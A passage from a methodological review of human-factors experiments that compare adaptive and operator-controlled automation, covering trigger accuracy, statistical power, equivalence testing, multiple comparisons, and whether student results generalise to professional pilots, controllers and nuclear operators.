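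The two experiments don't strictly conflict. Freeman's system changed the pace of a task that the person always did, and nothing moved between person and computer. Still, his yoked group shows why the control is worth having. Without it, he would probably have credited the EEG with a benefit that the schedule could deliver alone. (Members of the same research group, Mikulka, Scerbo and Freeman (2002), in *Effects of a Biocybernetic System on Vigilance Performance*, later published on this kind of system in the journal *Human Factors*.)

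Both NASA studies yoked one system-driven schedule to another, so neither let participants control the shifts themselves. Hilburn and colleagues did give some participants control, and their yoking equalised the number of shifts between the two conditions. But the replayed schedule did not respond to the person who received it, which makes it a very poor adaptive system. The slight advantage they saw for operator control may only mean that shifts work better when they suit the person, which a decent automatic trigger could also achieve.

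Giving a participant another person's automation schedule always risks a mismatch between the schedule and the participant's needs. If someone who tires easily calls for a lot of automation, the participant yoked to her may get far more than he wants. He is then at a disadvantage even if authority over the automation has no effect.

A closer test would record a participant's changes in automation level and replay them to her in a later session with the same sequence of task events. The amount and timing of automation would match her earlier choices, and only who decides and the effort of switching would differ. Her needs may change as she gets better at the task, so half of the participants would have to begin with a replay of someone else's schedule, or the researchers would need a second group to measure the effect of practice.

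### Why beating static automation is not enough

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, reported a clear advantage for adaptive over static automation. Sixteen young adults supervised a simulated drone and a ground vehicle in five-minute missions. They had to identify targets, steer the ground vehicle around obstacles, answer radio calls and press a key whenever an icon on the map jumped to a new place. People often miss such jumps, so the researchers measured situation awareness by how well participants detected them.

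In the manual condition, participants did everything themselves. In the static condition, software began to identify the targets for them about halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, the software did this only if the participant had noticed too few of the first four jumps, with 50 per cent as the threshold.

In the second half of the mission, participants noticed 57.8 per cent of the jumps with the adaptive aid and 42.9 per cent with the static one. They rated their workload at 23.8 out of 100 with the adaptive aid and 32.5 with the static one. Parasuraman and colleagues give the gain in detection as 54 per cent in one place and 34 per cent in another, but only the second figure roughly agrees with their averages.

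The experiment has no adaptable condition, because participants could not turn on the aid themselves. If they could have, they might have noticed 70 per cent of the jumps, or 45 per cent, and either figure would be compatible with everything that Parasuraman and colleagues found. Their comparison suits their question of whether adaptive automation adds anything to automation that does not respond to how the operator is doing.

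Even the adaptive aid's advantage over the static aid is hard to explain. The adaptive aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same halfway point as the static aid, so participants in the two conditions almost always received the same help at the same time. Leaving out the people who had not received the adaptive aid did not change the results. Because the aid came on in nearly every mission, choosing the right people to help cannot explain the gain, which probably came from chance or from some other difference between the conditions.

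Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that the aid levelled performance, because participants who had done badly caught up with those who had done well enough to go without it. Some of this catching up would happen without the aid, because people selected for a bad score on four jumps have partly had bad luck and will on average score better next time.

By the definitions used here, the "static" aid was also adaptive, because a clock switched it on mid-mission. The experiment therefore compared a clock with a performance check as the trigger for automation. This is easy to miss. Zhou and Liao (2022), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, describe the static aid as continuously available, which would be a different comparison, with twice as much automation in the static condition.

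### How often a trigger is right

A trigger meant to help overloaded operators is a detector, and detectors make mistakes. Suppose an operator is overloaded 5 per cent of the time, and the detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 85 per cent. It then detects 85 per cent of the overloaded moments and correctly does not trigger in 85 per cent of the others.

Out of 10,000 checks, 500 come during overload, and the detector flags 425 of them. The other 9,500 come when the operator is coping, and the detector wrongly flags 15 per cent of those, or 1,425. The system therefore takes over 1,850 times. About 23 per cent of those takeovers are justified, and in the rest the computer takes a task from someone who was coping.

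The general formula, with p for the share of time in overload, is:

share of justified takeovers = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The result depends heavily on p, as the table shows.

| Detector | Overloaded 5% of the time | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% sensitive, 85% specific | 23% justified | 59% | 85% |
| 90% sensitive, 90% specific | 32% | 69% | 90% |
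| 85% sensitive, 99% specific | 82% | 96% | 99% |

Prinzel and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment in which researchers could tell two levels of workload apart with 90 per cent accuracy from 1 to 11 seconds of brain signals. If a detector were that accurate at both levels, 90 per cent of its overload alarms would be right when the levels were equally common, but only about a third would be right if overload took up 5 per cent of a shift.

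Experimenters tend to make tasks hard on purpose, because an easy task leaves the automation nothing to improve. Parasuraman and colleagues chose the most demanding settings from an earlier trial for this reason. A trigger can therefore look reliable in the laboratory but be wrong most of the time in a job where overload is rare.

The example simplifies by treating every check as a separate takeover, whereas real systems usually wait for a signal to persist. Kaber and colleagues' system took over when a participant's score fell one standard deviation below her training average and returned control only when the score rose one standard deviation above that average. Such margins prevent many needless shifts but also delay help.

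The harm a false takeover does depends on the task. Zhou and Liao write that false alarms make operators waste effort checking whether the alarm is real and, after enough of them, respond late or not at all. When a computer takes over a task unnecessarily, the operator has to work out what it is doing and then reorient when the task returns. This could explain some of the complaints about adaptive systems, even if operators don't mind losing authority.

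Operators can also misjudge when they need automation. Zhou and Liao cite research in which people judged their own performance and workload inaccurately and with too much confidence. But pilots in a 1993 survey that Prinzel and colleagues mention named workload and urgency as their main reasons for using automated functions, so their choices do respond to need. A direct comparison of adaptive and adaptable automation therefore compares two imperfect ways of detecting need. Unless the researchers measure how accurate each was, they can't tell how much of the result came from accuracy and how much from who made the decision.

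### Scripted and modelled triggers

In some experiments the trigger had an unrealistic advantage. Melman and colleagues designed the road themselves, so they knew exactly where to put the preprogrammed shift points. A car on a real road can get curves from a map but has to detect dense traffic as it forms. The result for curves is probably close to the best an adaptive system could do there, and the experiment compared drivers who set the gain themselves with a system that made no detection errors.

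The workload model of Vogl and colleagues had a similar advantage, because the researchers had scored every combination of task demands in the simulator beforehand. No such complete list exists for a real flight. But the model took account only of these demands, not of how the pilot was coping, so it may have proposed many handoffs the pilot did not need.

How much a veto helps then depends on the accuracy of the trigger. If the system only suggested the 1,850 takeovers from the example, and the operator accepted 90 per cent of the justified suggestions and 20 per cent of the others, about 383 justified takeovers and 285 needless ones would remain. The justified share would rise from 23 to 57 per cent, but in 42 or 43 overloaded moments the operator would go without the help that the system had offered. If the trigger made no mistakes, a veto could only reduce the help the operator received.

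Better comprehension and radio scores with voluntary handoffs could therefore mean that pilots benefit from having a say, or that they were filtering out the model's mistakes. In the second case, a better model would shrink the advantage. Vogl and colleagues' data might help settle which, because the Army's version of the task battery can prompt pilots to rate their workload while they work. Researchers could count how many forced handoffs to automation came when the pilot's own rating was high.

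## Sample size and what a null result shows

An experiment that varied only who decides could still mislead if it had too few participants. The 2012 AutoCAMS experiment had 12 people per group, and Berretta and colleagues had between 6 and 11 per group. The studies by Melman and colleagues and by Vogl and colleagues each had 24 people, who all went through every condition.

### What a small experiment can detect

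Statistical power is the probability of getting a statistically significant result when a real effect exists. It depends on the significance threshold, the sample size and the size of the effect in the population (Collins and Watt, 2021, *Using and Understanding Power in Psychological Research*).

Researchers often express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose workload ratings on the NASA Task Load Index have a standard deviation of 20 points. If operators rate their workload 10 points lower on average with one system than with another, d is 0.5, which by convention is a medium effect.

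The average of a small group depends a good deal on who happens to be in it. With n people in each of two groups, chance alone makes the difference between the averages vary with a standard deviation of about √(2/n), measured in units of d. For 12 people per group, that is 0.41. The observed difference has to be about 1.96 times this large to be significant in a two-sided 5 per cent test. To pass that mark 80 per cent of the time, the true effect has to be larger still, by another 0.84 times. Solving for n gives the usual formula for planning an experiment:

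n per group = 2(z1 + z2)² / d²

Here z1 is 1.96, which comes from the significance threshold, and z2 is 0.84, which comes from the power the researchers want. For 90 per cent power, z2 would be 1.28.

For a d of 0.5, the formula gives 63 people per group. The exact answer is 64, because researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from the sample. *Mind the Style* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's tone affects people, also gives 64 for a d of 0.5, and 170 to 180 per group for a d of 0.3.

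The table shows how often researchers would get a significant result with different group sizes.

| People per group | True d = 0.3 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 | d = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 22% | 47% | 80% |
| 24 | 17% | 40% | 77% | 98% |
| 64 | 39% | 80% | 99% | over 99% |

With 12 people per group, an experiment has about a one in five chance of detecting a medium effect. It has 80 per cent power only if d is about 1.2, which would be 24 points on the workload scale. For the same power, a comparison between the 6 people who worked with Berretta's adaptive robot and the 11 who had the buttons requires a d of about 1.5, or about 1.8 after correcting for three pairwise comparisons.

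### No difference found

A null result means that the researchers did not find a significant difference, which does not show that the two systems perform equally well. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows which differences between the systems are still compatible with the data. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, 95 per cent of these intervals would contain the true difference.

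If two groups of 12 had exactly the same average, the confidence interval for d would run from about −0.8 to 0.8. On the workload scale, either system could still be better by as much as 16 points. The AutoCAMS experiment found no clear performance difference, but with groups this small, that is good evidence only against very large effects.

In Melman's experiment, 13 of the 24 drivers preferred to change the steering gain themselves, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from 35 to 72 per cent. A clear majority of similar drivers could therefore prefer either to change the gain themselves or to let the car do it.

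It is also a mistake to compare two systems by checking which of them differed significantly from a third. Berretta's adaptable and adaptive groups gave similar autonomy ratings, but only the adaptable group differed significantly from the static group. Berretta and colleagues rightly note that the adaptive group was smaller and its ratings more varied, but they also write that being able to adjust the robot by hand gave no advantage in autonomy. Their averages and standard deviations imply an interval for the difference between the two groups from about 1 point in favour of the adaptive robot to 1.4 points in favour of the adaptable one, on a scale from 1 to 5.

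A significant result from a small sample can be almost as imprecise. The adaptive robot finished its part of the assembly 1.07 standard deviations faster than the adaptable one, but the interval ran from 0.01 to 2.14.

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate power retrospectively from the effect they observed. Baguley (2004), in a review of power calculations in applied research, lists this as a common misuse. The calculation adds no information, because the observed effect and the sample size already determine the p-value. A result right at the significance threshold, for example, always gives a calculated power of about 50 per cent. Lakens (2023), in *Sample Size Justification*, advises researchers to justify the sample size before they collect data, since afterwards it is too late to make the study more informative.

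### Showing that two systems do about equally well

To support a claim of "no difference", researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the smallest difference that would matter in practice, which sets an upper and a lower limit. They then run two tests, one to show that the true difference is below the upper limit and one to show that it is above the lower limit. Both tests are significant when the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between the limits. The interval is 90 rather than 95 per cent because each test is one-sided at the 5 per cent level.

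Suppose a designer decides that a workload difference of less than 10 points does not matter. With 12 people per group, the 90 per cent confidence interval extends about 14 points either side of the observed difference. Even if both groups gave identical average ratings, the interval would run from about −14 to +14 and so extend past the 10-point limit in both directions. No observed difference could therefore show that the systems are equivalent.

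If the systems are equal, researchers need about 70 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that they differ by less than 10 points, and about 275 per group for a limit of 5 points. Showing equivalence therefore takes at least as many people as detecting a difference of the same size.

The choice of limit matters as much as the arithmetic. A limit of 20 points would make equivalence easy to show, but the result would tell the designer little. Researchers who cannot say in advance what difference matters can instead choose a sample large enough to give a reasonably narrow interval, which *Power to Detect What?* calls precision analysis. The paper also describes sequential analysis, in which researchers examine the data at planned points and may stop early if the answer is clear. It would suit direct comparisons well, because nobody knows how large the effects are and each extra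 pilot is expensive.

### Why small experiments exaggerate

Studies with small samples can miss real effects, a well-known risk that Berretta and colleagues mention among their limitations. Small samples also make the effects that researchers do find look too large.

With 12 people per group, the observed d has to be at least about 0.85 to be significant. If the true d is 0.5, every significant result overstates it, and the average significant result is about 1.1. If the true d is only 0.2, about one significant result in ten points in the wrong direction, which would lead researchers to recommend the worse system.

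This does harm mainly because significant results are easier to publish and more likely to appear in the abstract. *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* covers 26,841 statistical results from 3,801 papers in psychology and cognitive neuroscience. The median effect was 0.93 for significant results and 0.24 for nonsignificant ones. Some of that gap must come from real differences between the effects, but selecting results by significance would produce a gap even if every true effect were the same.

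Replication Index, a website about the replicability of psychological research, gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Early studies suggested a sizable average effect. Later large-scale tests found small effects, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The higher workload, fatigue and anxiety in the performance-triggered AutoCAMS group may also be real but smaller than they appeared. Designers can trust the direction of that result more than its size.

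Exaggerated effects also lead to more small experiments. Researchers who assume that d is 1.1 when planning their next study will calculate that 14 people per group are enough. If d is really 0.5, a study of that size will detect it only about one time in four. Planning this way seems to be common. McKay, Hubley and Carter (2023) found in *Low prevalence of a priori power analyses in motor behavior research* that most studies with a power analysis relied on estimates from earlier experiments or pilot studies, and that none planned for the smallest effect of interest.

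### The same people in every condition

Melman's and Vogl's experiments compared participants with themselves, which removes differences in skill between people. This gave them much more statistical power than the same 24 participants would have given in two separate groups. With 54 participants, for example, *Bloom* (2025), a study of a system for encouraging exercise, could detect a d of 0.39 for changes within people, but only 0.78 or larger for differences between two groups.

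A paired comparison needs about (z1 + z2)² / d² people, where d, the standardised paired difference, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. With 24 people, the comparison has 80 per cent power to detect a d of about 0.6.

This 0.6 is a standardized paired difference, so it is not directly comparable with a d of 0.6 between groups. The paired difference equals d divided by √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions. The two measures are equal when r is 0.5. The correlation is higher when people who do well with one system also do well with the other. If r is 0.8, 24 people are enough to detect a d of 0.38, but if r is 0.2, they are enough only if d is at least 0.76.

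Researchers who ignore this distinction can plan studies that are far too small. In G*Power, a popular program for calculating sample sizes, choosing a different option can change the required sample for the same type of design from 128 people to 34. *An evaluation of reproducibility and errors in published sample size calculations* reports that the program's default for designs that combine groups and repeated measures can give samples that are too small.

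Comparing several conditions also reduces statistical power. *Visualizing Placement Proposals for Window Arrangement in Mixed Reality* (2026) reports an experiment with the same basic layout as Melman's, in which 24 people each went through four conditions. After correction for the six pairwise comparisons, the experiment had 80 per cent power only for paired differences of about 0.73 or larger. Vogl and colleagues were somewhat better able to detect differences because their pilots experienced each kind of handoff in two blocks, and averaging the two reduces noise.

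The kind of handoff may make no difference to workload, or it may make a moderate one. The null result, a p-value of .205 from 24 pilots, corresponds to a standardized paired difference of about 0.27, with a confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.67.

When the same people take part in every condition, one condition can affect the next. If the computer has just spent ten minutes taking the tracking task from a pilot and returning it unpredictably, she may start the adaptable block warier of the automation and leave it switched off. A pilot who does the adaptable block first may learn when the computer is useful, and so understand better what the adaptive system is doing.

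Varying the order spreads practice and fatigue evenly over the conditions, but it does not remove carry-over that is stronger from one system to the other than the reverse. Researchers could check for this by comparing people who started with one system with those who started with the other. With 24 people, they would be comparing two groups of 12, which is enough to detect only very large effects. The experiment therefore has enough power for its main question only if carry-over is small, and 24 people are too few to test whether it is. With four conditions, there are 24 possible orders, so using them all would leave one person per order.

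### Many measures at once

Direct comparisons usually have few participants and many measures. Berretta and colleagues analysed nine outcomes. Vogl and colleagues measured workload with two rating scales, heart rate, heart-rate variability, pupil size and task scores, and used further measures for situation awareness and trust.

If two systems are identical and researchers test 12 independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. The outcomes in these experiments are related, since a pilot who feels overloaded probably also scores worse, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

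The Bonferroni method, which Berretta and colleagues used, limits false positives by dividing the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests. With 12 tests, each p-value has to be below about .004. The correction also makes real effects harder to find. With 12 people per group, the power to detect a d of 0.5 falls from 22 per cent to about 4 per cent, and researchers who want 80 per cent power need about 110 people per group instead of 64.

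Vogl and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with twice that, and so on. A result is therefore more likely to count as significant when other p-values are also small.

Vogl and colleagues also began by testing their measures of workload, situation awareness and trust as three sets. For each set, they tested the effect of the display, the effect of the handoff and the interaction between the two. At least six of these nine tests were significant, which would very rarely happen by chance alone. The findings are therefore unlikely to be all false positives, though the reported effects may be larger than the true ones. With 24 pilots, an effect must account for at least 16 per cent of the variance left after removing general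 differences between pilots to be significant. The significant effects accounted for 24 to 58 per cent.

Corrections do not help if researchers choose which tests to run or report after seeing the data. According to *Power Posing* (Simmons and Simonsohn, 2017), researchers may control for different variables, exclude participants they had previously included, transform a measure, or add a few more people until the p-value drops below .05. Each step may seem reasonable, but a few such choices can raise the chance of a false positive from 1 in 20 to nearly 1 in 2, according to simulations that Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn published in 2011, as reported in Replication Index's *What a Decade of P-Curve Tells Us About False-Positive Psychology* (2026).

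Excluding participants for a good reason can still affect the results of a small experiment. Berretta and colleagues dropped the four people who had misperceived what controlled the robot's speed, which left only six in the adaptive group. If the groups were initially about equal in size, most of the four came from the adaptive group. That group would then contain mainly people who had noticed the robot adapting to them, which might raise the group's ratings.

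Preregistration is the main remedy. Before collecting data, researchers publish a plan that names the main outcomes, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis. They can still explore other measures, but readers can see which results came from the plan. Berretta and colleagues took a step in this direction by naming flow and task demands as their primary outcomes and the other seven as secondary. This protects readers only if the researchers made that choice before seeing the results.

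Preregistration alone does not make samples larger. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendations in pre-registrations and internal review board proposals promote formal power analyses*, found that asking researchers for a power analysis led more of them to do one but did not lead to larger samples.

### Sample size and replication in human factors

Few articles in the journal *Human Factors* give readers enough information to judge these problems. *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors (2020–2024)* (Moussaoui, Marra-Dotts and colleagues, 2025) examined all the journal's articles from those five years and found that most did not mention transparency and openness practices, such as explaining the choice of sample size, preregistering or sharing data.

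Replication is the best protection against exaggerated effects, and it is somewhat more common in the journal *Human Factors* than in related fields. Doane, Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)*, found that about 9 per cent of studies explicitly set out to replicate earlier work. Hornbæk, Sander and colleagues (2014), in *Is Once Enough?*, found 3 per cent among 891 papers in human-computer interaction. The true figure for human factors may be higher, because *An investigation of the prevalence of replication research in human factors* found that researchers may not label their replications as such. But about three-quarters of the replications that Doane and colleagues found shared at least one author with the original study.

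The nearest estimates of sample size and power come from neighbouring fields. A 2016 survey by Caine, cited in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026), found a median sample of 20 people in user studies at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. *Have I Got the Power?*, by Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, found that most papers at recent conferences on human-robot interaction did not report a power analysis. In psychology, the median sample rose from 40 in 1995 to 122.5 in 2019, according to *Increasing Sample Sizes in Psychology over Time*. A direct comparison with 24 or 36 people is therefore normal for human-computer interaction but small for recent psychology.

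### Whether trained tasks need fewer people

Small experiments are defensible because a dozen people per group can be enough if effects are large and measurements are precise. Automation can make a very large difference to the tasks it takes over. Researchers train participants for minutes or hours, which makes their performance steadier and more alike than that of people new to the task, and the simulator records each person's performance thousands of times.

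Twelve people per group give 80 per cent power when d is 1.2. Some effects in this field are probably that large. In the NASA experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, workload ratings differed by about 24 points between groups of 12, depending on whether the shifts in automation followed the student's own brain signals.

But the defence applies best to comparisons between having automation and not having it. Adaptive and adaptable automation are both helpful, so they probably differ less from each other than either does from no automation. If the differences between them were consistently very large, small experiments would usually detect them, and in the same direction. Instead, the experiments often found no difference, and their results on workload conflicted.

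Measurement may be precise for tracking error, but it is probably less precise for ratings of workload and trust. Both of Berretta's primary outcomes, flow and task demands, came from a single question asked after each assembly. Imprecise answers add noise, which makes the standardised effect smaller. If only 60 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, a true d of 0.8 falls to about 0.62, and the number of people needed per group rises from about 26 to 42.

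McKay, Bacelar and Carter (2023) write in *On the Reproducibility of Power Analyses in Motor Behavior Research* that studies in that field may be underpowered on average. This is despite the field also using practised tasks that researchers can measure precisely, which should give it the same advantages. McKay, Hubley and Carter reviewed three journals and found a power analysis in only 13 per cent of 636 studies that tested a hypothesis.

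Researchers who cannot recruit more people can still gain statistical power. Baguley recommends reducing measurement error, strengthening the difference between conditions and choosing a more efficient design. In a direct comparison of adaptive and adaptable automation, researchers could collect several workload ratings per block instead of one, or use a task that changes between busy and quiet often enough for the timing of control shifts to matter. Recruiting very similar people also reduces noise, but Dix notes in *gaining power (1)* that an effect found in a narrow group of users may not hold for anyone else.

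## Student participants and professional operators

Many participants in these experiments were students, but designers want to use the results for pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators. To do so, designers have to assume that the scheme that worked better for students will also work better for professionals. Recruiting more students would make the results more precise for students but would not test that assumption.

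### Different scores and different rankings

Professionals usually score differently from students on a task that resembles their job, but a designer choosing between two systems only needs both groups to do better with the same one. Suppose students have an average tracking error of 20 with an adaptive system and 24 with an adaptable one, while pilots average 10 and 12. The pilots' error is half the students', but both groups do better with the adaptive system. If the pilots averaged 10 and 8 instead, a designer who relied on the student results would pick the wrong system for the cockpit.

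To find out whether the ranking changes, researchers have to test students and professionals with both systems and compare the two differences. Each difference has its own noise, so this takes more people than comparing two systems within one group. If each person uses only one system, the formula for planning an experiment becomes:

n per group = 4(z1 + z2)² / d²

Here d is the difference between students and professionals in how much better they do with one system than the other. Suppose students do better with the adaptive system by half a standard deviation and professionals do equally well with both. Then d is 0.5, and an experiment with 80 per cent power needs about 126 people in each of four groups, two of students and two of professionals, which means 252 professionals. If professionals instead do better with the adaptable system by half a standard deviation, d is 1.0 and 64 professionals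 are enough. Experiments in which everyone uses both systems need fewer people, but Vogl and colleagues had only 24 pilots and no students to compare them with.

### Why the ranking could change

A pilot with thousands of flying hours can hold a course while thinking about something else, so deciding when to use the automation takes less of her attention than it would for a student who learned the task an hour ago. This weakens one of the main arguments against adaptable automation. But she also needs the automation less, so the difference between adaptive and adaptable automation may be smaller for her. Handing a task to automation that performs at about a novice's level, as in Vogl and colleagues' experiment, doesn't worsen a novice's performance but might worsen an expert's.

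*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of what experience adds. Ten experienced military operators tracked a vehicle through a simulated city with either one unmanned aircraft or a linked pair. They kept the camera locked on the vehicle for 42 per cent of the time with the pair and 31 per cent with one aircraft. Without being told to, they often set one of the pair's cameras to a wide view and the other to a close-up.

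Experience may also change how well people judge when they are overloaded, and an adaptable system depends on this judgement. A controller who has worked the same airspace for years may know which half hour will be busy and hand over some of the work to the automation beforehand. Experience could also make her too confident that she can cope. Students' results with automation they switch on themselves may therefore not predict professionals' results, even if automation triggered by plant events or road position would work the same for both groups.

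Professionals are also used to answering for their mistakes, whereas a student who lets two simulated aircraft come too close loses nothing. A controller may therefore object when software takes over a task, or refuse to hand it over even when she should. Porat and colleagues mention a 2013 usability study in which pilots could move between four control modes, from manual control to highly automated "plays". The participants wanted more flexibility, including using several modes within one task.

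Professionals have habits from the automation they already use. Most pilots are used to an autopilot that they switch on themselves, so an adaptable system will feel familiar, while an adaptive system that takes the controls will not. They may also have learned to trust automation that rarely fails, and so check it less than a student would.

Practice could help adaptable automation by making it easier for people to decide when to use it, but overconfidence could make them use it too late. Only experiments with professionals can show the net effect.

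### Brain-signal triggers for air traffic controllers

Most experiments on adaptive automation with professionals or near-professionals have no adaptable condition. Two of the more realistic ones concern air traffic control. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) tested 12 students at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. They were about 23 years old and at the end of three years of training, but were not yet working controllers.

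Each participant directed simulated traffic for two 15-minute periods, which began easy and ended hard. In one period, software estimated workload from the participant's EEG. When the estimate passed a personal threshold, the radar screen changed to make the work easier. It showed only critical alerts, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, made collision warnings more noticeable and hid aircraft irrelevant to the participant's sector. In the other period, the screen never changed.

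The automation turned on more often in the hard part than in the easy part (p = .04). Participants reacted faster when it was available (p = .045), and in the hard part their EEG showed less workload (p = .04). Their ratings on the NASA Task Load Index did not differ significantly (p = .068), although Aricò and colleagues describe them as confirming the EEG result.

The participants had either this help or none. A cleaner screen might speed up reactions no matter who or what turns it on, so the faster reactions do not show that the EEG triggered the help at the right moments.

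Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon*, did test professionals, 14 working Italian controllers with an average age of 45. The two teams overlap, and several members worked for BrainSigns, a company spun off from the Rome university where they developed the method.

This second system had the opposite purpose: it was meant to keep controllers alert in a future job where the computer does nearly everything. The controllers supervised simulated traffic based on data from Munich airport for two 45-minute periods. Automation stayed at its highest level in one period, while in the other the system checked the controller's EEG every five minutes and gave some of the work back if vigilance had been mostly low.

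The average vigilance score, which runs from about 0 to 1, was 0.51 with the adaptive system and 0.42 with constant high automation (p = .002). The software classed controllers' vigilance as low 39 per cent of the time with the adaptive system and 60 per cent of the time with constant high automation. Controllers rated their workload slightly higher with the adaptive system, 43 against 38, but the difference was not significant.

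These results are weaker evidence for the adaptive system than they appear, because the main outcome is the same EEG score that triggered the system. The software was trained on a 15-minute calibration run, using the first five minutes, when controllers were answering questions about the traffic, as examples of high vigilance and the last five as examples of low vigilance. The score may therefore have measured how busy a controller was, in which case giving controllers more to do would raise it even if they were no better at noticing a problem.

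The eye-tracking results are also hard to interpret. Controllers looked at new aircraft slightly sooner with the adaptive system (p = .045). But when the system lowered the automation, it also highlighted aircraft that a controller had not looked at for a while, and the highlighting may have drawn their eyes. Controllers made fewer fixations per second with the adaptive system. Di Flumeri and colleagues interpret this as more careful looking, but acknowledge that more fixations could equally mean more active monitoring.

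Di Flumeri and colleagues report in their abstract that performance measures confirmed the benefit, but they explain in the discussion that they could not measure performance, because controllers have little to do when the automation works. They add that a proper check would need a condition in which the automation changes at random times. Without one, the study cannot rule out that any period of manual work would bring the same benefit. In Hilburn and colleagues' monitoring experiment, such a period seemed to help no matter who ordered it.

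The two experiments show that a brain-signal trigger can run in a realistic simulator with trained people, but not whether these people would do better with a switch.

### Experienced operators of unmanned aircraft

In the rest of their work, Porat and colleagues tested 3 to 10 experienced operators at a time in a simulated control room to find out how many vehicles one person can handle and when a team does better. None of the conditions was adaptive, and the researchers did not compare ways of shifting control, so these experiments cannot show whether adaptive or adaptable automation works better, even though the participants were experienced.

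In one set of tests, five men with four to seven years of experience monitored the technical condition of several aircraft. With a paper checklist, they needed about five minutes to check one aircraft and could not imagine supervising more than five aircraft. After the researchers put all the data on one screen and marked abnormal values, a check took two minutes. With further changes to the display, the men could supervise 15 to 17 aircraft.

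The same five men did every version, at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement. But an effect this large suggests that the display can matter more than the operator's experience. If one scheme in a direct comparison has a clearer display, professionals' experience will not necessarily make up for the difference.

Experienced operators can also be overloaded. When ten of them each had to use three aircraft to guard a building, follow a vehicle and scan a shoreline, seven gave up before the end. The spare capacity gained through practice is therefore limited, and a professional may need help from automation as much as a student does if the task is hard enough.

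### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

The best-known dispute about whether laboratory results hold for professionals concerns how much work to automate, not who shifts control. Christopher Wickens and others have argued that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but leaves people less aware of what is going on and less able to cope when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The main evidence is the 2014 pooled analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning objected to because few of its studies tested anyone but students.

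*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear power plant's control room. The crews carried out test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness improved as the computer did more, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

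Jamieson and Skraaning had doubted the idea for some time. Their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list simulator studies of automation going back to 1997 at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they had also questioned whether the existing data on human performance are good enough to guide the design of complex workplaces.

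Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply in the same issue of *Human Factors*, accept that the pooled analysis had too few studies of real operators. But they give five reasons why the nuclear experiment does not settle the question:

- **What failed:** a valve in the plant failed to close, while the computer support kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support itself fails.
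- **Situation awareness:** the questionnaire tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- **Operators' opinions:** the crews' own ratings suggested that they felt less involved when the computer did more, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- **Sample size:** there were eight crews in each condition, possibly too few to detect a difference in how they handled the failure.
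- **Normal operation:** the researchers did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare it with performance after a failure.

The point about the valve is the most serious. Support that keeps working could well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the result may not contradict the lumberjack effect. The result is still useful to designers, because plant equipment can break while the automation is working properly.

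The point about sample size is also fair. If eight crews went through every condition, the experiment had 80 per cent power to detect only standardised paired differences of about 1.2 or more. But low power cannot explain why situation awareness improved. The argument over that result is about what the questionnaire measured.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five points in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They saw no reason to dismiss null results and suspected that the lumberjack effect is trivially small outside the laboratory. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open, and on this evidence they are right.

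Even if the nuclear result is correct, it does not show that professionals respond to automation differently from students. The crews differed from typical laboratory participants in training, but they also worked in teams, on a different task, with a different kind of failure and a different measure of awareness. Any of these differences could have produced the result.

### Differences among students

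Differences among students can also help show whether the best scheme depends on the person. Bailey and colleagues' results, for example, suggest that an adaptive system may be most helpful to people who are prone to complacency. If professionals are less prone to complacency than students, such a system may help them less.

Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, studied attentional control, the ability to focus on what matters and switch between tasks. They gave 303 undergraduates a questionnaire on it and selected participants from the top and bottom quarters of the scores.

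In the first experiment, 36 students saw lines on a screen and heard tones, and had to pick out the ones that lasted for a shorter time. They could change how much the computer did at any time, from nothing to nearly everything. Students with low attentional control spent nearly half their time at the highest level of automation available, compared with 29 per cent for those with high attentional control. The researchers expected this, but the pattern of choices did not differ significantly between the groups.

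In the second experiment, 32 other students had to keep either a low or a high level of automation throughout. Students with low and high attentional control both did better at the high level, which doesn't support choosing a level to suit a person's attentional control. This evidence is weak because there were only eight people in each combination of group and level.

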